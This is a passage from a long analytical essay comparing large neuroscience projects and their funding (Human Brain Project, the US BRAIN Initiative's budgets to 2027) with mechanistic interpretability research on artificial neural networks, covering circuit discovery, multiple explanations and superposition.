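*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 review in *Scientific American* first published by *Nature*, puts the Human Brain Project's final budget at €607 million, of which €406 million came from the European Union. The EU grants listed in the project's *HBP at the Halfway Point* (2018), including one then still being planned, also add up to €406 million (54 + 89 + 88 + 25 + 150), so Pipa and colleagues seem to be mistaken in attributing the whole €607 million to the EU.

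The money paid for about 500 scientists and contributed to more than 3,000 publications. The best-known product is an atlas of the human brain with detailed maps of about 200 regions. The researchers made it from several people's brains, so it shows how much the position of each region varies from person to person. EBRAINS holds the atlas, more than 1,000 datasets, and tools for running simulations. Project scientists also developed neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate neurons, and opened two of them to outside users.

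The project's most promising medical work is on epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes stop seizures by removing the brain tissue where the seizures begin, but finding that tissue is difficult. Viktor Jirsa and his colleagues combine a patient's brain scans with a mathematical model to simulate seizures and estimate where they start. A trial called EPINOV recruited 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test whether this improves the results of surgery. The trial's results were still to come when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024.

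The epilepsy models draw little on the project's original plan to simulate each cell, because they describe the average activity of whole groups of neurons. Doctors can also use them to answer a definite question, and can check the answer by seeing whether the patient's seizures stop.

Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts, assessed the project for the Commission and judged its results "impressive". The project exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those that counted institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. These targets measured use of the tools, and the panel was more reserved about progress in understanding the brain. It described work to connect the brain's finest scales to behaviour as "still in its early phase", despite significant advances.

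Independent scientists disagreed about what to expect from such a programme. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left the project after signing the letter, told Scientific American that ten years of work should have produced a conceptual breakthrough but had not. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, thought it was defensible to emphasise gathering data over testing hypotheses, and called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

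In his 2021 essay, Frégnac described how the goal had shifted from explaining the mind to building databases that researchers could search and zoom through. He thought that once a funder has spent enough on such a project, it is "doomed to succeed", because nobody can risk calling it a failure. In 2023 he acknowledged the quality of the atlases and simulations but still found the results disappointing for the money. He had helped lead earlier European projects that the flagship absorbed, so he was not a neutral judge, and he said he had not used its technological platforms.

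EBRAINS nearly lost its funding when the Commission turned down an application for €38 million in March 2023. The Commission then reopened the call, and in January 2024 it launched a project with that amount to develop the service until 2026. Blue Brain was claiming success by the time it closed at the end of 2024, but its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defined success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The project's *Press Resources* give a total of 70 million neurons modelled, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

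### Data, theory or management

Missing data is enough to explain why nobody built the promised simulation. There was no human connectome in 2013, and there still isn't one. Markram knew the data was incomplete and expected to infer the rest from general rules, but the rat reconstruction shows how much his team had to estimate even for a tiny block of tissue.

Later work on small animals gives his idea some support, since Shiu and colleagues' fly model worked without a theory of feeding. But the model's neurons were very simple, so accurate wiring mattered more than the detail Blue Brain put into each cell. And the worm's wiring predicted its signals poorly, so a human connectome might not have been enough either.

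Missing theory better explains why researchers learned so little about how the brain works from the simulations they did build. Frégnac points out that the planners of the moon landings knew that success meant returning the astronauts safely, whereas it was unclear what result would have validated Blue Brain or the Human Brain Project. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was not involved, said that the project had no list of reasonable questions and that its goal was basically to understand the brain. According to Frégnac, the project's initial estimate for administration was 7 to 8 per cent of the total budget, as much as it planned to spend on its theoretical neuroscience programme.

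But the project did include theorists. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, recalls a group of European laboratories that tried to extract principles from data, express them as equations and build them into circuits. He says this work continued almost intact throughout the project. The project lacked a theory that its central simulation could test, and the record doesn't show that spending more on theory would have produced one.

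The evidence of bad management is the clearest of the three, but management explains less than the public row might suggest. Bad management lost the project laboratories, trust and probably partnering money. Some of the damage came before the project started, when a dispute between Markram and theorists led major German and British centres for computational neuroscience to withdraw. But the project had more than eight years left after the reforms of 2015 and still did not come close to simulating a human brain. Blue Brain, which kept the same leader for almost twenty years, did not come close either.

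The graphene flagship had the same funder as the Human Brain Project, a similar budget and far less controversy. Its leaders shared power more widely, and according to its own final report it delivered 60 to 70 per cent of the applications it had promised. It also had a much easier kind of goal, finding uses for a material that physicists already understood, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference between the two projects was due to management.

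Management made the other two problems worse. The 2014 plan would have cut both the experiments that could supply missing data and the cognitive research that could establish what the simulation should do. The Commission also had no consistent way to tell that the approach was failing, because the project changed its objectives and the Commission often changed the reviewers between phases. It could have asked Markram to make his method work on a worm or a fly first, and made the remaining funding depend on the result.

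## Whether money should go to theory or to large data consortia

The European Commission committed heavily to one plan, but most funders of brain research support many kinds of work at once. For them, the dispute between data and concepts is about where additional money should go. A theorist needs a salary, a few students and a computer, while a consortium needs instruments, technicians and years of coordination. However, hundreds of laboratories may use what the consortium produces.

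### How the money is divided

The American BRAIN Initiative gets its money from NIH's ordinary budget and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that scheduled ten years of extra payments. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that the ordinary budget supplied $468 million in 2022. In 2023 it supplied about half as much, but a very large Cures Act payment raised the total to its peak. When the Cures Act payments shrank, Congress did not restore the ordinary budget's contribution.

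| Fiscal year | Cures Act ($ million) | Ordinary NIH budget ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |
| 2027, if the ordinary budget stays flat | 0 | 234 | 234 |

In 2025 Congress held most of NIH at the previous year's level, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that it cut Cures Act money for brain research and precision medicine by $280 million. BRAIN lost $81 million of that. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in 'bad' NIH funding bill* attributes the 2026 rise in BRAIN's budget mainly to a larger scheduled payment.

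That payment was the last, and the House bill for 2027 contains no direct Cures Act money, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. BRAIN's funding will fall by 45 per cent in a single year unless Congress adds to its ordinary budget. A group of 150 organisations has asked for $468 million to prevent this. For NIH as a whole, the president requested $42.0 billion and the House committee approved $47.3 billion, slightly more than in 2026, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

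BRAIN's main programme for theorists, NIH's *Theories, Models and Methods for Analysis of Complex Data from the Brain*, offers small grants, most of which will cost $150,000 to $350,000 a year before the university's overheads. NIH announced about $500 million over five years for its cell atlas network in 2022, and about $150 million over five years for its brain connectivity programme in 2023. Together, these two programmes receive about $130 million a year. If overheads add 50% to a theory grant, the same money would pay for about 250 to 580 of them.

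No one can calculate from the records what share of BRAIN's budget goes to theory. NIH's notice gives no total for the programme. If NIH were running, say, 60 of these grants at an average of $375,000 with overheads, they would cost $22.5 million, or about 5 per cent of the 2026 budget. Even an exact count of the grants would not measure spending on theory, because the programme also pays for statistical methods, which many people would not call theory, and some theorists work on grants for experiments or inside the consortia.

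In the notice, NIH also gives priority to theoretical work on the large datasets that BRAIN and similar efforts produce, and excludes tools that analyse behaviour without using neural data. A researcher who wanted to follow Marr, and work out what problem an animal is solving before looking at its neurons, would probably have to seek funding elsewhere.

Private foundations have often been more willing to pay for theory. In 1994 the Sloan Foundation set up centres for theoretical neurobiology at five American institutions, and the Swartz Foundation later joined in supporting them. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation opened a computational neuroscience unit at University College London in 1998. The Simons Foundation's Collaboration on the Global Brain, which began in 2014, pays theorists and experimenters to work together, so its spending on theory is hard to separate out. Private foundations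 do not always favour theory, however. Simons and the Wellcome Trust also started the International Brain Laboratory, the consortium that produced the mouse decision map.

### What theory offers for the money

In "On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience" (2023), Daniel Levenstein and colleagues distinguish three uses of theories and models. Descriptive models, such as tuning curves, summarise data. Mechanistic models, such as Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly's feeding circuit, explain how parts produce a result. Normative models, such as Marr's theory of edge detection, explain why a system should work as it does, given some goal. A funder who wants "more theory" should therefore say which kind is missing. NIH's programme covers descriptive and mechanistic work well, but has less room for normative work that starts from the task a system has to perform.

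Levenstein and colleagues also recommend using models as experiments, in which a theorist builds in assumptions and finds out what follows from them. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar did this with artificial networks, and showed that recording a few well-chosen neurons can resolve questions that the wiring alone cannot. The Zuckerman Institute (2024) reports that Litwin-Kumar had renewed a grant from the theory programme for work on structure and function in wiring diagrams. If a connectome project can use results like this to choose which cells to record, it could save far more than a theory grant costs.

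A theory developed for one species can also apply to another. The ring model, which theorists devised for rats in the 1990s, turned out to fit flies, whose brains are very different. But the same example shows why reviewers struggle to judge theory in advance. The model's best confirmation came from flies, about 20 years after it was proposed. A panel reading the original proposal could have checked the mathematics, but would have had no good way to tell the model from the many mathematically consistent ones that no brain uses.

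The cost of a useful theory depends on how often theory grants produce one. At $375,000 a year, a five-year grant costs about $1.9 million. If one grant in 50 produced an idea as useful as the ring model, each such idea would cost about $94 million, a fraction of the price of the cell atlas network. At one in 500, each would cost nearly $940 million. Nobody has measured this rate, and people who disagree about funding theory may just be guessing different values for it.

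### What consortia offer, and what they commit

A consortium can get laboratories to agree on standards, which individual grants rarely do. If 20 laboratories each store recordings in their own format, they need 190 converters to translate between every pair, but only 20 to translate between each format and a common one. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NIH BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025) credits its cell census with bringing together more than 250 researchers to make the first comprehensive brain cell atlases. It also credits shared formats, such as Neurodata Without Borders, with making data much easier to reuse. Theorists benefit too, since many have no laboratory and depend on other people's recordings.

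The drawback is that a consortium has to choose its questions early and then keep paying for them. Suppose NIH had paid the full $130 million a year for its atlas and connectivity programmes as BRAIN's budget fell from $680 million to $402 million. Funding for everything else in BRAIN would have dropped from $550 million to $272 million, a cut of half, compared with two-fifths for BRAIN as a whole. NIH can trim existing awards, so the actual cut to other work may have been smaller. But The Transmitter reports that NIH deactivated applications to some BRAIN programmes after the 2024 cut. New applicants were therefore affected, even though the 2016 Cures Act had scheduled the drop in its funding before either programme began.

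Shared data also need maintenance after a project ends. NIH's planners acknowledge that funding archives through ordinary grant cycles leaves their long-term upkeep uncertain.

### Evidence from reuse, team size and grant size

Other laboratories use open brain data. De Vries, Siegle and colleagues found about 100 papers and preprints that reused two sets of recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, which measures activity in the mouse visual system. In human brain imaging, Michael Milham and colleagues (2018) traced more than 900 publications to one data-sharing initiative, most of them by people who had contributed no data. These counts do not show that the papers improved anyone's understanding, or that the same money spent on small grants would have produced fewer papers.

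The best-known evidence on team size is "Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology" (2019), in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They measured whether later work cites a paper instead of the sources it built on. The score is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *b* the number that cite both it and its sources, and *c* the number that cite only its sources. If *a* is 60 and *b* and *c* are each 20, *D* is 0.4. A high score means the paper has displaced its predecessors, and a negative one means it has mostly developed them. Scores fell as teams grew, even when the researchers compared papers by the same author.

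This gives some support to funding small groups, but the score is a poor guide to choosing between theory and data. A connectome that contains no new idea might score highly because users cite it without citing the microscopy papers behind it. A theory that made sense of an old puzzle might score badly because readers also cite earlier work on the puzzle. Small teams also include small experimental laboratories, so the result is weak evidence about theorists in particular. Wu, Wang and Evans concluded that science needs both small and large teams, because the large ones develop the ideas that small ones start.

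Studies of grant size support giving smaller grants to more researchers. Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie (2013) found that Canadian researchers with larger grants had more impact, but less per dollar. In 2010 Jeremy Berg, then director of one of NIH's institutes, looked at nearly 3,000 of its investigators and found that output levelled off once funding reached around $750,000 a year. Theory grants are well below that level, so these results do not suggest that theorists get too much. However, both studies count papers and citations, and neither applies to work that cannot be divided into small projects, such as mapping a brain.

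This evidence supports shifting a modest amount of money towards theory rather than replacing the consortia. A tenth of the yearly money planned for the atlas and connectivity programmes would pay for roughly 25 to 58 more theory grants, and losing it would slow those two very large projects somewhat. The shift would be a mistake if NIH already funds every good proposal it receives from theorists. The House committee wants NIH to publish success rates for each institute and type of grant, which would help to show whether good proposals are going unfunded, especially if NIH also broke the figures down by programme.

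### The 2025 roadmap

In November 2025 BRAIN published a ten-year plan that leans towards organising and applying what it already has. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) sets out four priorities:

- Connect nine separate archives, which hold nearly 12 petabytes of data, through common standards and eventually a search tool that uses AI.
- Develop treatments that act on particular circuits and cell types, using tools such as optogenetics.
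- Bring together research on the human brain, and move findings and devices from animals to people.
- Use AI to study neural circuits, and use what researchers learn about circuits to design better AI, a field called NeuroAI.

Theory had its own priority area in the 2014 plan but has none in the new one. The new plan still promises "fundamental principles of brain function" within ten years, and it puts interpretable models under NeuroAI. It argues for connecting the archives on the grounds that researchers cannot discover important relationships while the relevant data are in different places. This is true of some questions. For example, the researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex could relate wiring to activity only because they had matched the two for the same cells. Frégnac would reply that researchers with a better search tool still need to know what to search for.

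The plan gives behaviour more attention than critics of the 2014 report might expect. One of its databases will hold the results of a programme, launched in 2023, that synchronises detailed measurements of behaviour with neural recordings. This addresses the complaint that behavioural measurement was too crude, but it does not meet Krakauer and colleagues' demand that researchers first work out what the behaviour requires of the brain.

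The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* reports that John Ngai, the programme's director, began by gathering ambitions from about 100 people who work for it, whereas outside scientists had chaired the groups behind the two earlier reports. Outside researchers had mixed reactions. J. Anthony Movshon, of New York University, called the plan thoughtful and scientifically reasonable, but vague about how BRAIN would achieve its goals. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said. He also questioned how much BRAIN could add to NeuroAI when companies already invest so heavily in it.

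Joshua Sanes, of Harvard, found the human research among the most convincing parts of the plan, but guessed that the United States would not meet the goals in ten years if political conditions continued. Moriel Zelikowsky, of the University of Utah, worried about what the new priorities leave out. BRAIN had been a place for risky questions that suited no other part of NIH, and she said some proposals no longer had anywhere to go. Eve Marder doubted the value of planning ten years ahead when colleagues were struggling to keep their laboratories open and nobody knew what would happen to funding the next year.

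### Funding conditions in 2026

Marder's objection applies to both sides of the dispute. Congress has largely protected NIH's total budget, but the money reaches laboratories late and in fewer grants. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) reports that by early July 2026 NIH was committing funds 42 days behind its usual pace. Renewals were about four times as likely to arrive at least 90 days late as they were from 2021 to 2024. A former NIH official blamed staff losses and an extra stage of review that she called a "black hole". The health department said the agency's strategy promotes rigorous, evidence-driven research.

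NIH also gave out 37 per cent fewer neuroscience grants in 2025 than in 2024, partly because it paid for more of them in full upfront. Suppose a programme has $10 million a year and supports ten five-year grants at $1 million a year each. Two end every year, which frees $2 million to start two more. If the programme must pay for new grants in full, each costs $5 million, so $2 million is not enough for one. The number of new grants can recover once the old commitments run out, but that may be too late for a laboratory whose grant ends during the change.

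The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) describes a call that gave scientists 38 days to form teams of three to six investigators and apply for about $1 million a year. Such a tight deadline favours people who already have partners and a plan. The funding works out at roughly $170,000 to $330,000 a year per investigator, close to the size of a theory grant, so theory, though much cheaper than a consortium, is not obviously cheaper than a share in a small experimental team.

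Politics could affect which ideas get money. In September 2026 the White House planned a board of political appointees with a direct role in NIH's grant decisions, then dropped it after objections from Congress, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) reports that senators of both parties were drafting language to keep political influence out of those decisions. The 2027 budget was still unsettled in early December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that a stopgap law expires on 11 December and that the White House was preparing for another lasting until 31 March. Such short-term funding makes it hard for a consortium to hire staff for five years or for a theorist to promise a student three years of support.

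These conditions affect some kinds of research more than others. NIH spending on machine learning and AI rose by $468 million in 2025. In *Amid funding uncertainty, neuroscientists report a mix of cynicism, persistence* (Singer, 2026), Kameron Decker Harris, a computer scientist at Western Washington University, said he would apply for more private grants because his work is close to AI, where there is "lots of money". He still expected his group to shrink.

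Researchers who want to start with behaviour have a harder time getting funded. The National Science Foundation's directorate for social and behavioural sciences is an important funder of basic research on cognition, including questions with no obvious medical use. McMurray (2026), in *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*, reports that none of the $1.5 billion in new opportunities the foundation announced in August came from that directorate. The directorate also hosts an international programme in computational neuroscience but, with its budget empty, has earmarked no money for it, though other partners could still pay. Rhea Eskew, a psychologist at Northeastern University who studies how people detect colour, had a grant from the directorate until July. He found no relevant call to apply to and few private sources, so he stopped his experiments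 and laid off his technician and most of his undergraduate assistants.

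## Which of these arguments apply to artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and anyone who has its files can record the activity of every unit at once. If neuroscience is limited mainly by a lack of data, a trained network should be far easier to explain than a brain.

Mechanistic interpretability attempts this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. This is close to what Marr wanted at his middle level of analysis.

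### The vocabulary of interpretability

Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, the strengths of its connections, and adds up the results. A common type passes on the total if it is positive and sends zero otherwise. With inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and −4, it sends (2 × 3) + (1 × −4) = 2. A unit's output is called its activation and corresponds roughly to a neuron's firing rate. A weight corresponds to the strength and sign of a synapse.

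Engineers choose a network's objective, such as predicting the next word in a text, but not its weights, which a training program adjusts until the network does well at the objective. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Early interpretability researchers asked what single units respond to, much as physiologists plotted tuning curves for single neurons. But many units respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for features, which are interpretable properties such as "this image contains a curve". They usually define a feature as a direction in a space with one axis per unit. Neuroscientists describe population activity in the same kind of space.

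A circuit is a set of units or features whose connections together carry out a task, like the fly's feeding circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying these connections.

Interpretability researchers also have versions of the neuroscientist's main experiments. In probing, they train a simple program to read a fact from the activations, as Meshulam and colleagues read a mouse's choice from its neurons. In ablation, they switch off a component, the equivalent of a lesion. In patching, they replace a component's activation with its activation on a different input, which is a more exact intervention than optogenetics allows.

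A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features:

*x* ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*m*</sub>*d*<sub>*m*</sub>.

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a feature's direction in a learned dictionary, and each *f* is how active that feature is. Training penalises both errors in reconstructing *x* and activity in the features, so most of the *f*s are zero for any one input. The method resembles the matrix factorisation that Jonas and Kording tried on the microprocessor, but the dictionary can hold far more features than the network has units.

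### What complete access changes

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah argued that his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same units the next day. He knows which units are connected and the strength and sign of every connection. Researchers elsewhere can study the identical network, so when one group identifies a unit as a car detector, another can check.

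Olah can also change anything in the network he studies. He cites work by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who rebuilt a large part of a vision network from scratch and spliced it into a model. This work comes much closer than most recordings of neurons to passing Marr's test of whether a finding helps anyone program a computer.

Some of Olah's advantages apply mainly to the vision networks he was studying. Those networks contain many copies of each unit, one for each position in the image. Not counting copies, the early stages of one such network have only about 1,000 units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Large language models have far too many distinct units for anyone to study each by hand. Another advantage was that researchers could see what a unit detects by generating an image that strongly activates it. Later work found that such images can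 look compelling but have only a weak connection to what the network computes.

Even with complete access to a model, researchers can record its activations on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible prompts of just ten pieces. And outside researchers often can't get a commercial model's weights or training data.

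Even so, researchers with full access can measure almost everything about a network. Gao and Ganguli (2015) discussed artificial networks whose wiring, activity, learning rule and entire training history are known, and thought it was still unclear what understanding such a network would mean. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) similarly argue that engineers know the hardware, software and training objective of current systems, yet cannot predict many of a model's abilities from them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" because it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework.

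When researchers with this much access to a network cannot explain it, the cause is more likely to be a lack of concepts, methods or labour than a lack of data. Labour is easy to overlook, but a shortage of it could leave a field far from finished even if its concepts and methods were good. If checking one feature takes an hour, one person working full-time can check 1,000 in about six months, but ten million would take about 5,000 years.

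### What each side would expect to find

Most of these arguments were about brains, but they lead to different predictions about artificial networks. The case for building tools first implies that examining more of a network at once will reveal structure that nobody saw in single units. Frégnac's argument implies that researchers will produce long catalogues of features without a theory of how the model works. Jonas and Kording's result suggests that researchers will get plausible but sometimes wrong explanations unless they test their methods on systems whose workings are already known.

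Marr and Krakauer would expect little progress until someone specifies the task. The training objective that engineers write down is not specific enough, because predicting the next word is as broad a goal as catching prey. To complete "The capital of France is", a model needs a stored fact, while to complete "17 + 25 =" it needs a way to add. The objective is the same in both cases and doesn't specify how to add.

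Researchers can partly test the tools-first view against Marr's. The tools-first view gains support if larger tools reveal algorithms that nobody had proposed, and Marr's gains support if the tools succeed mostly on tasks like arithmetic, where people already know the right answer and several ways to reach it.

### Whether a trained network has a short explanation

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Kording and the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap suggest that some networks may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. They note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say in comparable detail how it tells a cat from a dog.

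Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter a lot. They think recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of particular facts that can't be worked out from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil.

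They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Poggio had reached a similar view when he put learning above Marr's levels of analysis. They also reject a comparison with physics that the Brain Activity Map's supporters had found encouraging. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, but each neuron may be different and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

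This is a good argument against expecting a short, complete account of a language model, but a weaker one against explaining how the model does one particular thing. A dictionary cannot be compressed to a page, but how to look up a word in it is easy to explain. Similarly, a network's stored facts could be incompressible while the procedure for retrieving them is simple. Lillicrap and Kording offer their view as a conjecture and allow that someone may eventually understand such networks. They add that brains could turn out to be easier to understand, for instance if they are more modular.

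### How hard it is to find a circuit

Suppose a short explanation does exist, in the form of a small circuit that can produce some behaviour by itself. A researcher could find the smallest such circuit by testing every subset of units. A network of 50 units has 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) subsets. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years, and each extra unit would double the time.

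Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a better method could avoid this. They proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard even if the circuit only has to work for one input, and harder still if it has to work for every possible input. Most computer scientists believe that any algorithm that solves every case of an NP-hard problem needs time that grows explosively with the problem's size. Finding a circuit remains hard in networks with few layers, and even when a circuit close to the smallest is good enough.

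More data would not help, because the proofs already assume complete knowledge of the network. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) makes a similar argument about research that tries to understand the mind by starting from its physical parts. It shows that the computational difficulty remains even without many of the usual practical obstacles.

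This supports part of Marr's argument. A small circuit that works for a given input may be hard to find, but it is easy to check by switching off everything else and running the network. Someone whose theory of the task suggests where to look might therefore skip most of the search. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a search for a specified algorithm cannot find one that nobody has thought of.

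Adolfi and colleagues' proofs are about the worst case. They show that finding a circuit is hard in some networks. A trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Researchers can also look for a circuit that meets weaker requirements. If they remove units one at a time until the behaviour breaks, the units present just before the break are enough to produce the behaviour, and they know that at least one of those units is essential to that circuit. With 50 units, this takes at most 50 tests.

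Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They think this explains the mixed record of a popular kind of automatic search developed by Arthur Conmy and others. The search goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the behaviour. It often finds something interesting, but the circuit may contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs. For example, if one unit adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing either changes the answer, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing.

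Other researchers are working within these limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automatic searches with provable guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs about four times as much computation each time the number of places it examines in the model doubles, which is manageable. If NP-hard problems can't be solved this quickly, as most computer scientists believe, such a method can't always find the smallest circuit, but many researchers don't need the smallest one.

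Adolfi and colleagues also found that, in any of the networks they studied, it is easy to identify the units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. This is the search for a grandmother cell. Marr thought that finding one would explain very little, so identifying these units does not mean that researchers are close to understanding the network.

### When several explanations fit

The circuit a researcher finds may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is on, but not both. Another is to check whether A is on without B, or B without A.

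The network had two inner layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and could interpret each one as logic gates in an average of about 536 consistent ways. They also took each of the two procedures and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the same effect as changing the corresponding step in that procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

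The problem was worse in larger networks. As the width of the inner layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for larger systems. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to tell two explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop after four tasks. Some of the 85 circuits may also reflect real redundancy. If a network contains several circuits that could each do the computation, showing that each one works does not show which one the network uses.

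The problem also occurs beyond toy tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* reports that researchers can get several different circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they analyse it.

Knowing how one cell type really behaved helped researchers choose between versions of the fly visual system model that had the same wiring. Méloux and colleagues already had every activation and weight, so no further measurement could help them choose between explanations. They needed a better criterion for which explanation was right, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a field limited by its concepts. They acknowledge the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls the network, in which case having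 several explanations may not matter.

### Borrowing neuroscience's lessons

Neuroscientists have dealt with similar problems for decades, and some researchers want interpretability researchers to learn from them. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Martina Vilas, Federico Adolfi, David Poeppel and Gemma Roig argued that critics of interpretability were raising issues that cognitive neuroscience had already faced. Poeppel had also co-written the 2017 paper that put behaviour first, and his influence on the framework is easy to see. Méloux and colleagues describe the framework as calling for explanations at several levels, which researchers should then try to disprove by properly testing hypotheses.

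Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more specific about what each kind of evidence can show. They warn that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it, and then give five principles, which amount to asking:

1. Is this unit, feature or circuit the right thing to explain the behaviour with?
2. Does the network use the information that researchers can read from it?
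3. What does the component do, beyond making a difference?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same in other conditions or other networks?

The second question matters for probing because language models can encode grammatical properties that they do not need for the task. A successful probe therefore does not show that the information affects the output.

The third argument concerns ablation. Suddenly silencing a certain song area in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden change seems to disturb other areas that can otherwise work without the silenced one. Language models pose the opposite problem, because when researchers remove one component, later ones can partly compensate immediately, which can hide the removed component's importance.

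For the fourth question, Hu and colleagues use an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, activity there soon returned to its previous course. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggested that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by silencing one side alone. A researcher can run this kind of comparison much more quickly on an artificial network.

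The two proposals differ mainly in where researchers start. Vilas and colleagues put more weight on explicit hypotheses at several levels, while Hu and colleagues let researchers start with almost any interesting component and revise that choice as evidence comes in. Hu and colleagues' approach suits a field where experiments are easy to run, and it would catch many of the mistakes that Jonas and Kording made deliberately on the chip. But their principles are better at exposing bad explanations than at suggesting good ones. Jeffress developed his model of how animals locate sounds by thinking about the problem, and rules of evidence would not have produced it.

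The fifth question matters most for large catalogues of features. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points may produce different individual features, although the features as a group occupy much the same part of the activation space. Similarly, the components of a language model's circuit can change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. In such cases, a list of features from a single run would include many details that another run would not reproduce.

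## Whether larger interpretability tools have produced understanding so far

In 2023 researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer toy language model. A year later they extracted millions of features from commercial models, and some hoped that a large enough dictionary of features would list everything a model represents. Others have since compared the results with simpler methods, random networks and systems whose workings they already knew. The tools have explained some things, but rarely because the dictionary was bigger.

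### How superposition led to the tool

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because of the idea that networks store more features than they have units, which would explain why many units respond to several unrelated things. In "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks can do this by giving features directions that partly overlap, which they called superposition.

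Suppose a network has two units and three features, with directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three totals are 1, −½ and −½, so the network reads 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, each at strength 1, it reads ½, ½, 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and it reads 0, 0, 0. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once, as when a text mentions only a few of the subjects a model represents.

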